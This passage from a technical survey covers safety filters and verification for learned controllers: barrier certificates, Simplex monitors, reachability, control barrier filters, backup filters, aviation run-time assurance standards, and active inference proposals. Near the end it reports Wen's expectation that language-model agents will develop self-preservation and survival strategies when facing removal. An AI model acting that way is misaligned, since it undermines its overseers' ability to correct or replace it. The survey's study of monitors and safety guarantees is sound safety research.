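where γ ≥ 0 is a number chosen for each triangle, b limits the slope of W, c is the triangle's size and L is the plant's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which one step can magnify the distance between two states. The term b·L·c covers the most that can go wrong between the corners. The inequality at finitely many points therefore proves invariance for all the states in between, with certainty and not just with high probability.

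The guarantee depends on L. If engineers estimate L from the same data and the estimate is too low, the proof fails without warning. The method also needs many samples. For a nonlinear system with two states, it used 10,201 samples spaced 0.02 apart. The algorithm needed 12 iterations to find a valid barrier and another 66 to enlarge the set. Across the experiments, each iteration typically took between 1 and 110 seconds. A uniform grid with the same spacing in six dimensions would need about 10¹² samples. Strong and colleagues' method can add samples only where the proof needs them, but they report results only for two-dimensional systems.

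Their method can certify a set only if every state on its edge moves strictly inwards, because the error term rules out edge states that stay on the edge. In the example, x = 1 is on the edge of the recoverable set and, without disturbance, stays put under full reverse. With time steps of 0.1 seconds and samples 0.02 apart, the error term limits the certified interval to about 0.79. Placing the samples ten times closer together raises that limit to about 0.98, but no finite number of samples raises it to 1.

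### Why proof is hardest near the edge

Lyapunov functions run into the same difficulty. Take the example without disturbance again, with u = −3x cut off at ±1 and V = x². For x between 1/3 and 1, as before,

dV/dt = 2x(x − 1)

This is −0.5 at x = 0.5, −0.18 at x = 0.9 and −0.02 at x = 0.99, and it reaches zero at x = 1, the edge of the region of attraction. A verifier needs some margin, because it works with bounds over boxes and with rounded numbers. If it needs V to decrease at a rate of at least 0.05, it must have 2x(1 − x) ≥ 0.05, which holds only up to

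x = (1 + √0.9)/2 ≈ 0.974

A fixed margin also fails near the equilibrium, for |x| below about 0.11, because V is already close to zero there and can barely decrease further. A margin proportional to V, as Yang and colleagues use, solves that problem but does not help at the edge. Requiring dV/dt ≤ −0.05·V certifies the example only up to x = 0.976.

A better choice of V would not remove the difficulty. If the region of attraction is bounded, a path that starts on its edge stays there forever. If V fell at some minimum rate everywhere on the edge, it would fall without limit along that path. But the edge is closed and bounded, so a continuous V is bounded on it, and the rate of decrease must reach zero or come arbitrarily close to it somewhere on the edge. Only a V that rises to infinity at the edge avoids this, and a network with finite weights cannot represent one.

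A decrease that approaches zero also takes more computation to prove. A crude verifier might bound the two terms of dV/dt = 2x² − 2x separately. Over an interval from a to b, it obtains dV/dt ≤ 2b² − 2a, which is negative only if b² < a. Near x = 1, each interval must therefore be narrower than the distance from its right end to the edge. Six intervals are enough to go from 1/3 to beyond 0.974, and five more are needed to pass 0.999.

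With one state, this takes little computation. With n states, the edge is a surface of n − 1 dimensions, and each halving of the distance multiplies the number of boxes needed along it by 2^(n−1), which is 32 for six states and 128 for eight. The linear bounds in α,β-CROWN are tighter and slow this growth, but do not stop it. When Strong and colleagues used an algorithm to choose where to add samples, most of the refinement took place near the border of the certified set.

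Testing is a poor substitute in this region because the system moves slowly there. Without disturbance, the system recovers from a start at x = 0.99 but fails from a start at x = 1.01. After one second of full reverse, the two runs have reached only 0.973 and 1.027, and the failure takes 4.6 seconds. A shorter simulation would miss the failure. Similarly, the unprotected networks in Barbara and colleagues' experiments looked stable in short runs but not in longer ones.

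The certified region therefore lies strictly inside the recoverable set, so an agent that stays where its proof applies must avoid some states from which it could recover. In the example, these states make up 2.6 percent of the interval. In eight dimensions, the same shortfall in every direction would exclude about 19 percent of the recoverable set's volume, all of it next to the edge.

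## Guarantees placed outside the learned controller

Verifying a neural controller can take hours even with eight dimensions. Many engineers instead leave the network unverified and let a small verified component decide which commands the motor executes. The component's proof does not depend on the network, so it still holds after retraining, software faults or a complete change of agent. It also holds at the start of training, when the agent's actions are close to random.

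### Switching to a simpler controller

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, set out the idea in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). He illustrates it with sorting in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (2008). Suppose engineers have proved a slow sorting program correct but cannot do the same for a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the items in a list, but not add, delete or change any, and a short verified routine checks that the result is in order. If the check fails or the fast program runs out of time, the slow program sorts the list. The combined system is correct whatever fast program is used, even if a person does the sorting instead.

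A control command is harder to check, because often nobody can tell whether it is the right one. But an engineer can check where it leads. Sha's Simplex architecture consists of a complex high-performance controller, a simple fallback controller with its own proof, and a monitor that applies a fixed rule at every decision:

1. The complex controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor works out which states the system could reach before the next decision, allowing for disturbances.
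3. If the fallback controller could keep the system safe from all of those states, the motor executes the command. Otherwise the fallback controller takes over.

Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation that Sha supervised, treats this as a general way to combine two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

In the running example, dx/dt = x + u + w, the control u = −3x, limited to ±1, can serve as the fallback. It keeps the system safe when it starts anywhere in the recoverable set, |x| ≤ 0.8. If decisions come every 0.1 seconds, a command held between decisions takes the state from x to about 1.105x + 0.105(u + w). To keep the state recoverable under the worst disturbance, the monitor can accept any command at x = 0.6, only u ≤ 0.05 at x = 0.7, and only full reverse (u = −1) at x = 0.8.

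The argument holds only if faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the monitor or the fallback. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), which applies Simplex to systems with deep neural networks, relies on a hypervisor, a program that divides one computer into isolated domains, to partition the cache and reserve memory bandwidth. The fallback must also act in time. If an agent pushes outwards at full strength from x = 0.7 and the worst disturbance acts in the same direction, x reaches 0.8 in about 0.05 seconds. Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, point out that existing methods of designing backup controllers do not consider a real-time deadline for the correction.

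Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a practical example. Its normal flight controller is complex and optimised for a wide range of conditions. Its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the region that the secondary controller can stabilise.

### Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

The monitor needs to know from which states recovery is possible. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability is the continuous-time form of the step-by-step recursion for the recoverable set, and it treats the control and the disturbance as opponents in a game. With ℓ(x) = 2 − |x| as before, the value B(x) is the smallest ℓ that the system will ever reach if the control does its best and the disturbance its worst. With a disturbance added, the equation that Tayal and colleagues give for B becomes

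min { max over u of min over w of ∇B(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u + w), ℓ(x) − B(x) } = 0

If the worst moment is now, B equals ℓ. If it lies ahead, the best control holds B constant until then. The recoverable set is again the set of states where B ≥ 0.

Programs usually solve the time-dependent version of this equation, extending the horizon T step by step. For the example, the answer at |x| ≥ 0.8 is

B_T(x) = 1.2 − (|x| − 0.8)·e^T

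which is at least zero up to |x| = 0.8 + 1.2·e^(−T). With a horizon of one second, the computed set reaches 1.24. Two seconds bring it down to 0.96 and three to 0.86, and it approaches the true edge at 0.8 only as T grows. A horizon that is too short therefore errs on the dangerous side, because it includes states that have merely not failed yet.

A filter built on the exact value function can leave the agent's actions unchanged until the next state might have a negative value, and then apply the best control. No filter can interfere less and still be safe. But computing the exact value function requires a grid, and *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) puts the practical limit at six continuous state variables. A neural network can approximate B in higher dimensions, but the guarantee is lost unless somebody verifies the approximation.

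### The barrier filter as a quadratic programme

A monitor that waits until the last moment has to intervene hard. A control barrier function can restrict the agent earlier and more gently. At each decision, the filter looks for the permitted command closest to the agent's:

minimise |u − u_agent|²

subject to ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u + w) ≥ −α·h(x) for every |w| ≤ 0.2, and |u| ≤ 1

The decay rate α > 0 is the fastest rate at which the filter lets h shrink, relative to h's current size. Because the objective is quadratic and the constraints are linear in u, this is a quadratic programme, which computers solve quickly and reliably.

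For the example, take h = 0.64 − x² and α = 1. When x is positive, the worst disturbance is w = 0.2, and the condition is

−2x(x + u + 0.2) ≥ −(0.64 − x²)

Solving for u gives

u ≤ 0.32/x − 1.5x − 0.2

If the agent proposes u = 0.5 at x = 0.3, the motor receives 0.417. The limit tightens steadily towards the edge, and compares as follows with the Simplex monitor described above:

| State | Barrier filter permits | Simplex monitor permits |
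|---|---|---|
| x = 0.2 | any u | any u |
| x = 0.3 | u ≤ 0.417 | any u |
| x = 0.6 | u ≤ −0.567 | any u |
| x = 0.7 | u ≤ −0.793 | u ≤ 0.05 |
| x = 0.8 | u = −1 | u = −1 |

The guarantee holds whatever the agent intends. If the agent always commands full power outwards and the disturbance always pushes the same way, h shrinks exactly as e^(−t) where the filter is active. Starting from x = 0.5, the state reaches about 0.79 after three seconds and never reaches 0.8.

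With a single constraint and no limit on the command, the programme has a solution that needs no solver. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, write the condition as a·v ≥ b, where v is the commanded velocity, a = ∇h and b = −α·h. If a proposed v falls short, the filter adds

(b − a·v)·a/|a|²

This is the same kind of projection that Manek and Kolter use to correct a network's predictions. It needs little enough computation to run inside 4,096 simulations at once.

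Computers act at intervals, which limits how large α can be. Yang, Werner and colleagues prove a bound for a simple system with time step Δt, under the condition that 0 ≤ 1 − αΔt < 1. The example violates this condition when α = 20 and decisions are 0.1 seconds apart. The filter then permits full outward thrust at x = 0.7, and by the next decision the state may have reached 0.90, where the worst disturbance makes failure unavoidable.

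### Filters that look ahead

A predictive filter avoids having to find a function h for the whole state space. At each decision, it searches for a short sequence of commands that starts as close as possible to the agent's proposal. The predicted states must all be safe, and the last must lie in a small set where a known controller can hold the system indefinitely. If the search finds nothing, the filter can continue with the rest of its previous plan, which still reaches that set safely if the prediction was right.

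A backup filter is simpler still, because it considers only one way home. Engineers choose a backup controller and a small base set that they can certify. At each state, the filter simulates the backup controller for T seconds and checks that the path stays safe and ends in the base set. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) combine these two requirements in a single barrier function:

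h(x) = min { smallest safety margin along the simulated path, margin inside the base set at time T }

The states with h ≥ 0 form an invariant set, though nobody has to compute the set as a whole.

In the example, let the backup be u = −3x cut off at ±1, and let the base set be |x| ≤ 1/3, where the motor does not saturate. Under the worst disturbance, the backup reaches the base set within T seconds from any state up to

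|x| = 0.8 − 0.467·e^(−T)

A one-second simulation certifies |x| ≤ 0.63, a two-second simulation certifies |x| ≤ 0.74, and a three-second simulation certifies |x| ≤ 0.78. A short horizon is therefore conservative here, the reverse of its effect in Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. The computation needed for each check grows with the length of the simulation and moderately with the number of states, so the method can work on systems with too many states for a grid.

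The size of the certified set also depends on the backup controller. Yun and colleagues train a network to serve as this controller. Its reward is β^N if it reaches the base set safely after N steps, with β slightly below 1, and zero if it never does, so it learns to reach the base set quickly. The network needs no certificate because the simulation checks the route each time. A poor network makes the certified set small, but the set is still safe. In a three-state vehicle model, with a long enough horizon, the certified set covered 98 percent of the largest possible one on the cross-section that Yun and colleagues examined.

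### Too cautious, stuck, or without a permitted action

A filter reduces performance whenever it blocks an action the system could have survived. Suppose the task in the example requires the agent to hold x = 0.7. Without disturbance this takes u = −0.7, but the barrier filter with α = 1 requires u ≤ −0.793. The state drifts back to 0.62 and stays there, even though the agent is still trying to raise it. Raising α to 5 solves the problem because the agent can then hold any position up to 0.76.

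Stalls of this kind also occur in larger systems. In *Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Aware Latent-Space Motion Planning*, Ravula and Ramesh (2026) filter the plans of a seven-joint robot arm. They explain that a decay rate near zero makes the planner stall beside obstacles, while a high rate permits steps so large that the filter's linear approximation becomes inaccurate and the arm collides. Rates between 0.10 and 0.20 worked best. With these, the arm reached its target without collision in 75.6 percent of trials with one fixed obstacle, 12 percentage points more than with the best collision classifier. With random obstacles, it succeeded in 33.0 percent. Ravula and Ramesh attribute this drop to training the barrier on the movements of a planner that ignored obstacles, because the filtered planner visited different states.

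Tuning does not prevent every deadlock. A robot heading straight for a goal behind a pillar can stop in front of the pillar, because the filter removes the forward motion and nothing adds sideways motion. The robot avoids a collision but does not reach the goal. The agent has to find the way around, and it can learn to do so only if it trains with the filter in place.

The more serious objection is that the quadratic programme may have no solution under actuator limits, as happened with the barrier B = 4 − x². With h = 0.64 − x², full reverse satisfies the condition everywhere in the set, so a permitted command always exists. A valid barrier function for the real motor would avoid the problem, but is hard to find. Backup filters have an advantage because the backup controller already respects the limits, and its command is always a solution inside the certified set. A disturbance larger than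 the model allows can still push the state out of that set. In the example, the condition at x = 0.85 requires u ≤ −1.10, but the filter can apply only −1, which may not bring the state back unless the disturbance eases.

### Ground-collision avoidance on the F-16

The best-known operational system of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, overrides a human pilot rather than a learned controller. The US Air Force began installing it on operational F-16s in 2014. While the pilot flies, a computer repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up at about 5 g, and compares that path with a stored terrain map. When the predicted path is about to enter a buffer above the ground, the computer flies the manoeuvre and then returns control to the pilot.

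This system is a backup filter in which the untrusted component is a human pilot. The Air Force has credited it with saving more than ten pilots, including some who had lost consciousness in hard turns. Its designers addressed the complaint that such filters are too cautious by ranking not impeding the pilot above preventing collisions, and by setting the system to act later than an alert pilot would. Pilots who fly low on purpose would otherwise have switched it off.

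The record is stronger evidence for the architecture than for any particular learned agent. Pilots rarely fly into the ground, while an agent early in training may try to many times an hour. The system also works because a pull-up is nearly always available at altitude and the terrain doesn't move.

### Agents trained behind a filter

Oh and colleagues prove that a perfect safety filter does not lower the best performance a reinforcement learning agent can safely achieve, although researchers had long suspected that filters would. A perfect filter replaces an action only if the action could take the system out of the largest set in which it can stay safe. The proof treats the filter as part of the environment. Every action is safe in this filtered environment, so an ordinary learning algorithm can explore freely, and any algorithm that converges on standard problems also converges there.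 The best policy in the filtered environment, run through the same filter, performs as well as the best safe policy in the original one.

This holds because a perfect filter leaves every safe action available and replaces each unsafe one with a safe one, so the agent can still follow any safe policy. The barrier filter in the example is not perfect in this sense, because at x = 0.6 it blocks u = 0, which the Simplex monitor shows to be recoverable. The theorem also covers only the result of unlimited training, not how long training takes.

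Oh and colleagues trained a simulated car to circle quickly inside walls or to reach a goal among pillars. One filter simulated a learned fallback policy to check that it could stop the car. With this filter, the car had no violations during training across both tasks and five random seeds, and its final scores matched or exceeded those of agents trained without a filter. A second filter, which relied only on a learned value function, allowed some violations, but fewer than the unfiltered methods. Stopping is an unusually convenient fallback that an aircraft does not have.

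Yun and colleagues chose a harder test, a simulated ten-state quadrotor. Its target path is a vertical loop of radius 1.5 m whose top is half a metre above a 3 m ceiling, so following the path exactly would take the quadrotor across the failure boundary. The filter is the last layer of the policy network, and training adjusts the network through it. The theorem holds for all network weights, so the combined agent is safe by construction as long as the filter stays fixed, in the same sense as the controllers with built-in stability.

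| Method | Safe episodes | Position error |
|---|---|---|
| Learned backup filter | 100% | 0.59 m |
| Hand-designed backup filter | 100% | 1.34 m |
| Barrier filter (CBF-RL) | 100% | 3.71 m |
| Large penalty for violations, no filter | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
| Constrained policy optimisation, no filter | 70.0% | 10.62 m |

Each row covers 10,000 episodes. The barrier filter performed poorly because rotation affects altitude only indirectly, so the filter could use thrust but not rotation to stay below the ceiling. The learned backup improved recovery most from states near the ceiling, where it returned home in 69 percent of cases, compared with 36 percent for the hand-designed backup. Each decision took 0.62 milliseconds on a graphics processor.

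The unfiltered agent with a large penalty violated the limit in only about one episode in a thousand, and by at most 4 mm, so its experimental results were close to those of the filtered agents. Ten thousand episodes without a failure support a failure rate below about 0.03 percent under the same conditions. The theorem guarantees a failure rate of zero, but only for a known, deterministic model with no disturbance.

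The guarantee weakens when engineers have no model to start from and must learn one. In *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kaypak, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026) learn both the dynamics and the barrier while the agent operates. Their planner samples action sequences and discards any in which the expected value of h falls below 95 percent of its previous value in a step. If it finds no permitted sequence after five attempts, it ignores the task and maximises the safety margin.

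This method was the only one in their comparison that stayed safe in all 1,000 evaluation episodes of each of the six simulated tasks. Early in training the planner often had no permitted sequence, but this never happened in the final evaluation. The proven guarantee is much weaker. In one car episode, a standard bound on the probability of leaving the safe set stayed close to 1 throughout, which is too loose to be useful. A new bound was close to 0 for the next half second, but rose near the walls when Kaypak and colleagues extended it to 0.8 or 1 second. Both calculations used the true noise distribution, which the agent does not know.

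Comparisons between safe learning methods warrant some suspicion. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022), Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues tried to replicate earlier results and found that some studies had given the safe agents easier starting states or better-tuned settings. Once they corrected for this, almost all the claimed improvements disappeared.

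### Whether the agent comes to depend on the filter

An agent that trains behind a filter never experiences the consequences of its worst proposed actions. Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 agents to find out what happens when the filter is removed after training. They conclude that agents "sometimes" become dependent on it, and that the outcome varies with the random seed. Yang, Werner and colleagues ran a similar test with a simulated robot that had to reach a goal among obstacles.

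| Task and training | Success with filter | Success without |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, filter only | 100% | 100% |
| Spacecraft docking in 2D, filter only | 92% | 34% |
| Spacecraft docking in 2D, filter and penalty | 73% | 46% |
| Spacecraft docking in 3D, filter only | 50% | 44% |
| Spacecraft docking in 3D, filter and penalty | 89% | 92% |
| Robot navigation, filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Robot navigation, filter and safety reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |

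The docking tasks penalize the agent whenever the filter intervenes. In the navigation task, the safety reward also falls as the correction gets larger. Both give the agent a reason to propose safe actions itself. In the navigation task, an agent trained with neither the filter nor the safety reward succeeded in 51.4 percent of trials, which was better than an agent trained with only the filter and then run without it.

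In the most extreme case, Yun and colleagues removed the filter layer from their trained quadrotor, and the share of safe episodes fell from 100 percent to 0. This drop is expected, because the target path passes through the ceiling and only the filter prevented the agent from following it. When they added the filter to an agent that had trained without it, safety was again 100 percent, but tracking errors were 41 to 45 percent larger than for the agent trained with the filter, because that agent had learned to rely on it.

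In some designs, the safety filter does most of the controlling. *Learning When to Act* (2026) trains agents to choose both a command and how long to hold it. In a variant of the pendulum task with a fixed holding time, the filter overrode the agent on 80.6 percent of steps, so the resulting controller was essentially the conventional backup.

Yang, Werner and colleagues trained a humanoid robot with a filter and a safety reward. Unlike most researchers who work on filters, they then ran the robot without one, partly because noisy sensors make an explicit filter hard to operate. The robot avoided obstacles even when told to walk into them, and it climbed stairs 0.3 m high that a policy trained without the barrier terms could not climb. But without the filter the robot has no safety guarantee, and in their navigation task the unfiltered agent failed in 7.3 percent of trials.

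If the filter stays in place, an agent's dependence on it does not affect the proof, but it does affect what happens when the proof's assumptions fail. If the disturbance in the example rises to a steady 0.25, an agent that relies on the filter may be close to x = 0.8, where even full reverse can no longer hold it. An agent that uses u = −3x settles safely at x = 0.125. A penalty for interventions is worth having even if nobody plans to remove the filter, because it keeps the agent away from the edge, where errors in the model matter.

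### What aviation authorities accept

Aviation has long combined components of unequal reliability. Sha describes an autopilot certified to Level A, the strictest software level, which takes steering commands from a guidance system certified only to Level C. Under the usual software standards, developers trace code back to written requirements, which nobody can do for the individual weights of a neural network. Regulators also expect catastrophic failures in large civil aircraft to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours, and simulation runs of the kind described above fall far short of demonstrating such a low rate.

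In industry, run-time assurance means placing a monitor and a recovery function around a component that nobody can fully verify. The standards body ASTM International published a practice for it, F3269, for unmanned aircraft in 2017 and extended it to aircraft systems generally in 2021. Under F3269, a complex function, which may be learned, can operate within bounds that a safety monitor enforces by switching to a recovery function. Developers must assure the monitor, the switch and the recovery function to the level required for the hazard, but can assure the complex function to a lower level. F3269 is a consensus standard, not a regulation, so an applicant still needs the authority's agreement to rely on it.

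Rules for the learned component itself are less advanced. In 2024 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued guidance for machine learning that assists people or works in a team with them. The guidance covers supervised and unsupervised learning, but not yet reinforcement learning. In November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on its first formal regulatory proposal for trustworthy AI. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap distinguishes systems that finish learning before they enter service from those that keep learning in operation, and recommends starting with lower-risk uses. It does not create a new route to approval.

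For an agent trained by reinforcement learning, a certified monitor is therefore the more practical option at present. It requires a recovery function that works from every state the monitor allows, and a way to measure those states without relying on another unverified network. The F-16 meets the second requirement with an altimeter and a terrain map. A drone that detects obstacles with a camera and a neural network does not meet it, because the monitor cannot respond to an obstacle the network misses.

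## The case that active inference agents keep themselves within bounds

Built-in constraints and safety filters require an engineer to decide beforehand which behaviour is safe and to prove something about it. Advocates of active inference believe that an agent can keep itself within bounds by avoiding observations that are improbable under its own model. The neuroscientist Karl Friston proposed this idea about twenty years ago as a theory of the brain, and later extended it to any system that persists. *Free Energy, Value, and Attractors* (Friston and Ao, 2012) gives the example of a fish, for which being out of water is a surprising state.

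### Perception and action

An active inference agent contains a generative model, which is a joint probability distribution p(y, x) over observations y and the hidden states x of the world that cause them. The surprise of an observation is −ln p(y), a number that is large when the model makes the observation improbable. An exact calculation has to add up the probability of y over every combination of hidden causes. De Vries (2026), in *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents*, points out that 80 unknowns with ten possible values each already require 10⁸⁰ terms. The agent therefore holds an approximate belief q(x) and computes the variational free energy:

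F = E_q[ln q(x) − ln p(y, x)] = −ln p(y) + KL[q(x) ‖ p(x|y)]

Here E_q is an average under q. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL is the average of ln(q/p) and measures how much two distributions differ. It is never negative, and it is zero only when they agree. F is therefore an upper bound on surprise, and the agent can calculate F because the first expression contains only the agent's belief and its model.

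The agent can lower F through perception, by changing its belief q until it matches p(x|y). It can also act to bring its next observations closer to what the model predicts. In Friston and Ao's version, the model includes a prediction of how the agent's own state will move. This prediction replaces a control law, and action removes the difference between predicted and actual motion.

In the running example, dx/dt = x + u + w, suppose the model predicts a return to zero at dx/dt = −2x, and the agent measures position and velocity. Leave the motor limit aside for now. The free energy then contains the term κ(dx/dt + 2x)²/2, where κ is the weight on errors in velocity. Moving u down the gradient of this term gives

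du/dt = −κ(dx/dt + 2x) = −κ(3x + u + w)

If κ is large, u settles almost at once near −3x − w. This is the feedback u = −3x with an extra term, −w, that cancels the disturbance. Friston and Ao consider this an advantage over optimal control, which they think can recover from a disturbance but not cancel it.

But the loop is stable only if κ > 1. With κ = 0.5, the control follows the same gradient too slowly, and x oscillates with growing amplitude. The motor limit is a separate problem. At x = 1.1, the model predicts a velocity of −2.2, but the state still moves outwards at 0.1 even with the motor in full reverse.

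### Goal priors and the choice of a policy

An active inference agent has no separate reward. Its designer expresses preferences as a goal prior, a probability distribution p̂(x) that makes desired outcomes probable. For each candidate plan u, which this literature calls a policy, the model predicts a distribution q(x|u) over future states. The expected free energy of the policy is

G(u) = KL[q(x|u) ‖ p̂(x)] + E_q(x|u)[H(y|x)]

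The first term, risk, measures how much predicted outcomes differ from preferred ones. The second, ambiguity, is the average of H(y|x), the entropy of the sensor readings in state x, so minimising it favours states in which observations are informative. In de Vries's formulation, the agent gives each policy a probability proportional to exp(−G(u) − C(u) − P(u)), where C penalises policies that depart from what the learned model predicts and P represents habits.

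Suppose a drone can stay high in fog or descend into clear air near the ground. Its goal prior assigns probability 0.495 to each altitude and 0.01 to a crash. In fog, the sensor shows either of two readings with equal probability, so the entropy of the reading is H = ln 2 ≈ 0.69. In clear air, one reading has probability 0.99, so H ≈ 0.06. After a crash, the reading is certain, so H = 0.

| | Stay high | Descend |
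|---|---|---|
| Predicted probability of high, low, crashed | 0.99, 0, 0.01 | 0, 0.95, 0.05 |
| Risk | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Ambiguity | 0.69 | 0.05 |
| Expected free energy G | 1.37 | 0.75 |

If C and P are the same for both policies, the drone descends with probability 0.65, although descending makes a crash five times as likely. The clearer view outweighs the danger because risk depends on the goal prior only through its logarithm. Even if the goal prior for a crash is lowered to one in a million, descending still has the lower G. Staying high becomes the better policy only when the prior falls below about two in a billion. Setting it to exactly zero doesn't help, because both policies have some chance of a crash and would therefore both have infinite risk.

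A chance constraint instead directly limits the probability of leaving the safe set. With a 2 percent limit, the drone could not descend, no matter how much it might learn by doing so.

### From persistence to a Lyapunov function

The argument starts from the fact that some systems persist. An organism's temperature stays within a certain range, and the organism usually dies if its temperature leaves that range. Friston and Ao express this by assuming that agents are ergodic, meaning that over a long period, the share of time an agent spends in each state settles to a fixed distribution p(x), its steady-state distribution. Random fluctuations alone would spread the states out without limit, so a system that persists must have an average motion, or flow, that leads back to probable states. The system need not settle at a point, and Friston and Ao compare complex agents to a car that keeps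 moving within a small margin of error.

Write the dynamics as dx/dt = f(x) plus random noise, and let Γ be half the covariance of the noise. If p is a steady state, and Γ and Q do not vary with x, the average flow has the form

f = (Γ + Q)∇ln p(x)

where Q is an antisymmetric matrix. The Γ part climbs towards more probable states. The Q part, called solenoidal flow, circulates along contours of equal probability. With surprise L = −ln p(x), the rate of change along the average flow is

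dL/dt = −∇L·Γ∇L ≤ 0

Q drops out because it moves the state only along the contours. Surprise therefore behaves like a Lyapunov function for the average flow.

Suppose the example has u = −3x, no motor limit, and white noise of strength σ = 0.2 in place of the bounded disturbance. The noise adds a random displacement of variance σ²·dt in each short interval dt, and the steady state is a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.1. Surprise is then 50V plus a constant, where V = x² is the earlier Lyapunov function. The formula can also be used in reverse to choose the control. A standard deviation of 0.05 requires an average flow of −8x, and therefore u = −9x.

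An agent cannot observe hidden states directly, but Friston and Ao argue that it is enough to minimise the surprise of its sensations. Free energy is a bound on this surprise. Their argument requires a smooth one-to-one relation between hidden and sensory states, and sensors that are equally sensitive across the range of states. A sensor that saturates near the failure boundary does not meet the second condition.

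### The resemblance to feedback control

*Bayesian Mechanics for Stationary Processes* (Da Costa, Friston and colleagues, 2021) works through the argument for Gaussian steady states. It divides the world into external states η, sensory states s, active states a and internal states μ. The sensory and active states together form a Markov blanket, a statistical boundary. Once the blanket states are known, the internal states give no further information about the external ones. In a bacterium, the membrane could be the sensory part of the blanket, and the filaments that move the cell could be the active part.

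Under these assumptions, and if the internal states have enough capacity to represent the external ones, the average internal state encodes the best estimate of the external state. Given the sensory state, the average active and internal states minimise the free energy, which here amounts to minimising

[s, a, μ]·K·[s, a, μ]ᵀ

where K is the inverse covariance of these states at steady state. The expression is a quadratic penalty on distance from a set point of zero, and Da Costa and colleagues interpret K as a set of control gains. They then replace the sensory signal with a chain of its integral, its value and its derivative. The active states now appear to correct all three, as a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller does. More than 90 percent of controllers in engineered systems are of this kind or omit only the derivative.

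The resemblance is real, but Da Costa and colleagues reverse the engineer's reasoning. They assume a process that has already settled and calculate the gains from its distribution, whereas an engineer chooses gains and then proves that the loop settles. They therefore conclude only that such a system will "look as if" it responds to disturbances in order to recover its steady state.

### When free energy rises

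Surprise about the whole system, agent and environment together, never increases along the average flow. But free energy depends only on the blanket and internal states, and it can rise while the whole system is returning to its steady state. Da Costa and colleagues demonstrate this in a simulation with two external, one sensory, one active and two internal variables. When they start it from an improbable sensory state and average over many runs, the free energy does not fall monotonically. The cause is solenoidal flow, which follows the contours of the full distribution and can cross the contours of the free energy. Without noise or dissipation, the free energy would oscillate forever. Da Costa and colleagues expect only momentary rises in living systems.

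Near a failure boundary, a momentary rise may be enough. Consider an external state η and a sensed state s that are independent in the steady state, each with standard deviation 1, and whose average flow is

dη/dt = −0.2η + s

ds/dt = −0.2s − η

Suppose a disturbance leaves the system at η = −3 and s = 0. The combined surprise, (η² + s²)/2 plus a constant, keeps falling while s rises to 2.2 after 1.4 seconds. If failure lies at |s| = 2, the system fails even though this Lyapunov function is decreasing. An engineer using the same function would certify only starting states with η² + s² < 4, because without noise the paths from those states never reach the boundary.

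An agent that observes everything can have a steady state and still fail. In the example with u = −3x and no motor limit, raising the noise to σ = 1 gives a standard deviation of 0.5. The state then spends only 0.006 percent of its time beyond |x| = 2, but it first gets there after about eight minutes on average. Forward invariance rules out even one such excursion, which matters when failure is permanent, as in an aircraft crash.

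### Proposals for safer machines

Researchers have nevertheless proposed active inference as a basis for safer engineered agents. De Vries, an electrical engineer, makes this case for robots. A conventional robot may combine a vision module, a planner, a PID controller and a learning algorithm, each with its own objective. An active inference robot would do all of this by minimising free energy, through small local calculations that exchange messages over a network. Each calculation runs only when its inputs change, so the robot can stop calculating at any moment and act on its current beliefs. A vehicle tens of milliseconds from a collision would get an answer in time, and a lost sensor or a weak battery would make its beliefs less accurate without stopping the whole system.

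These properties would be useful close to failure. But an answer that arrives on time can still be wrong, and de Vries gives no bound on the error of an interrupted calculation. The case is an argument illustrated by a sketch of a robot football team, and it includes no benchmark comparisons. De Vries describes its engineering side as "largely unvalidated".

Wen (2025), in *A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference*, proposes an architecture that combines active inference with large language models. The agents state their observation model, their expectations about change, their preferences and their initial beliefs in ordinary sentences, so that people can read them. A language model assesses free energy by reasoning in words from two mathematically equivalent formulas until its interpretations of them agree. The agents form a hierarchy in which humans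 at the outermost layer pass preferences down. The prompts contain fixed safety constraints, and a lower agent's error cannot spread upwards without a higher agent's explicit approval.

Wen describes these features as safety guarantees built into the design, but offers no proof or experiment, only a plan to test the architecture on abstract puzzles. Agreement between the two interpretations would show only that the model is consistent, because the same mistaken belief about the world could satisfy both formulas. The approval step resembles the monitor in a Simplex architecture, but the approver is another language model with no safety proof of its own.

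Wen also expects the agents to develop self-preservation and bargain over resources, and recommends watching obsolete agents that face removal for survival strategies. The main protection is that agents must state such goals in readable language. Wen acknowledges that research on the internal workings of language models casts doubt on whether this makes the agents transparent.

*Free Energy Risk Metrics for Systemically Safe AI* (Walters, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) derives a measure of cumulative risk from free energy. The measure requires people to state only their preferences over outcomes. In a simplified driving simulation, gatekeepers, a kind of safety filter, use it to estimate the danger to the vehicles around them and intervene in a vehicle's driving policy when necessary. Traffic became safer even when only a small share of the fleet had gatekeepers. The simulation is evidence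 of lower risk under the simulated conditions, but it does not prove that any vehicle stays within its recoverable set.

### Persistence is a premise

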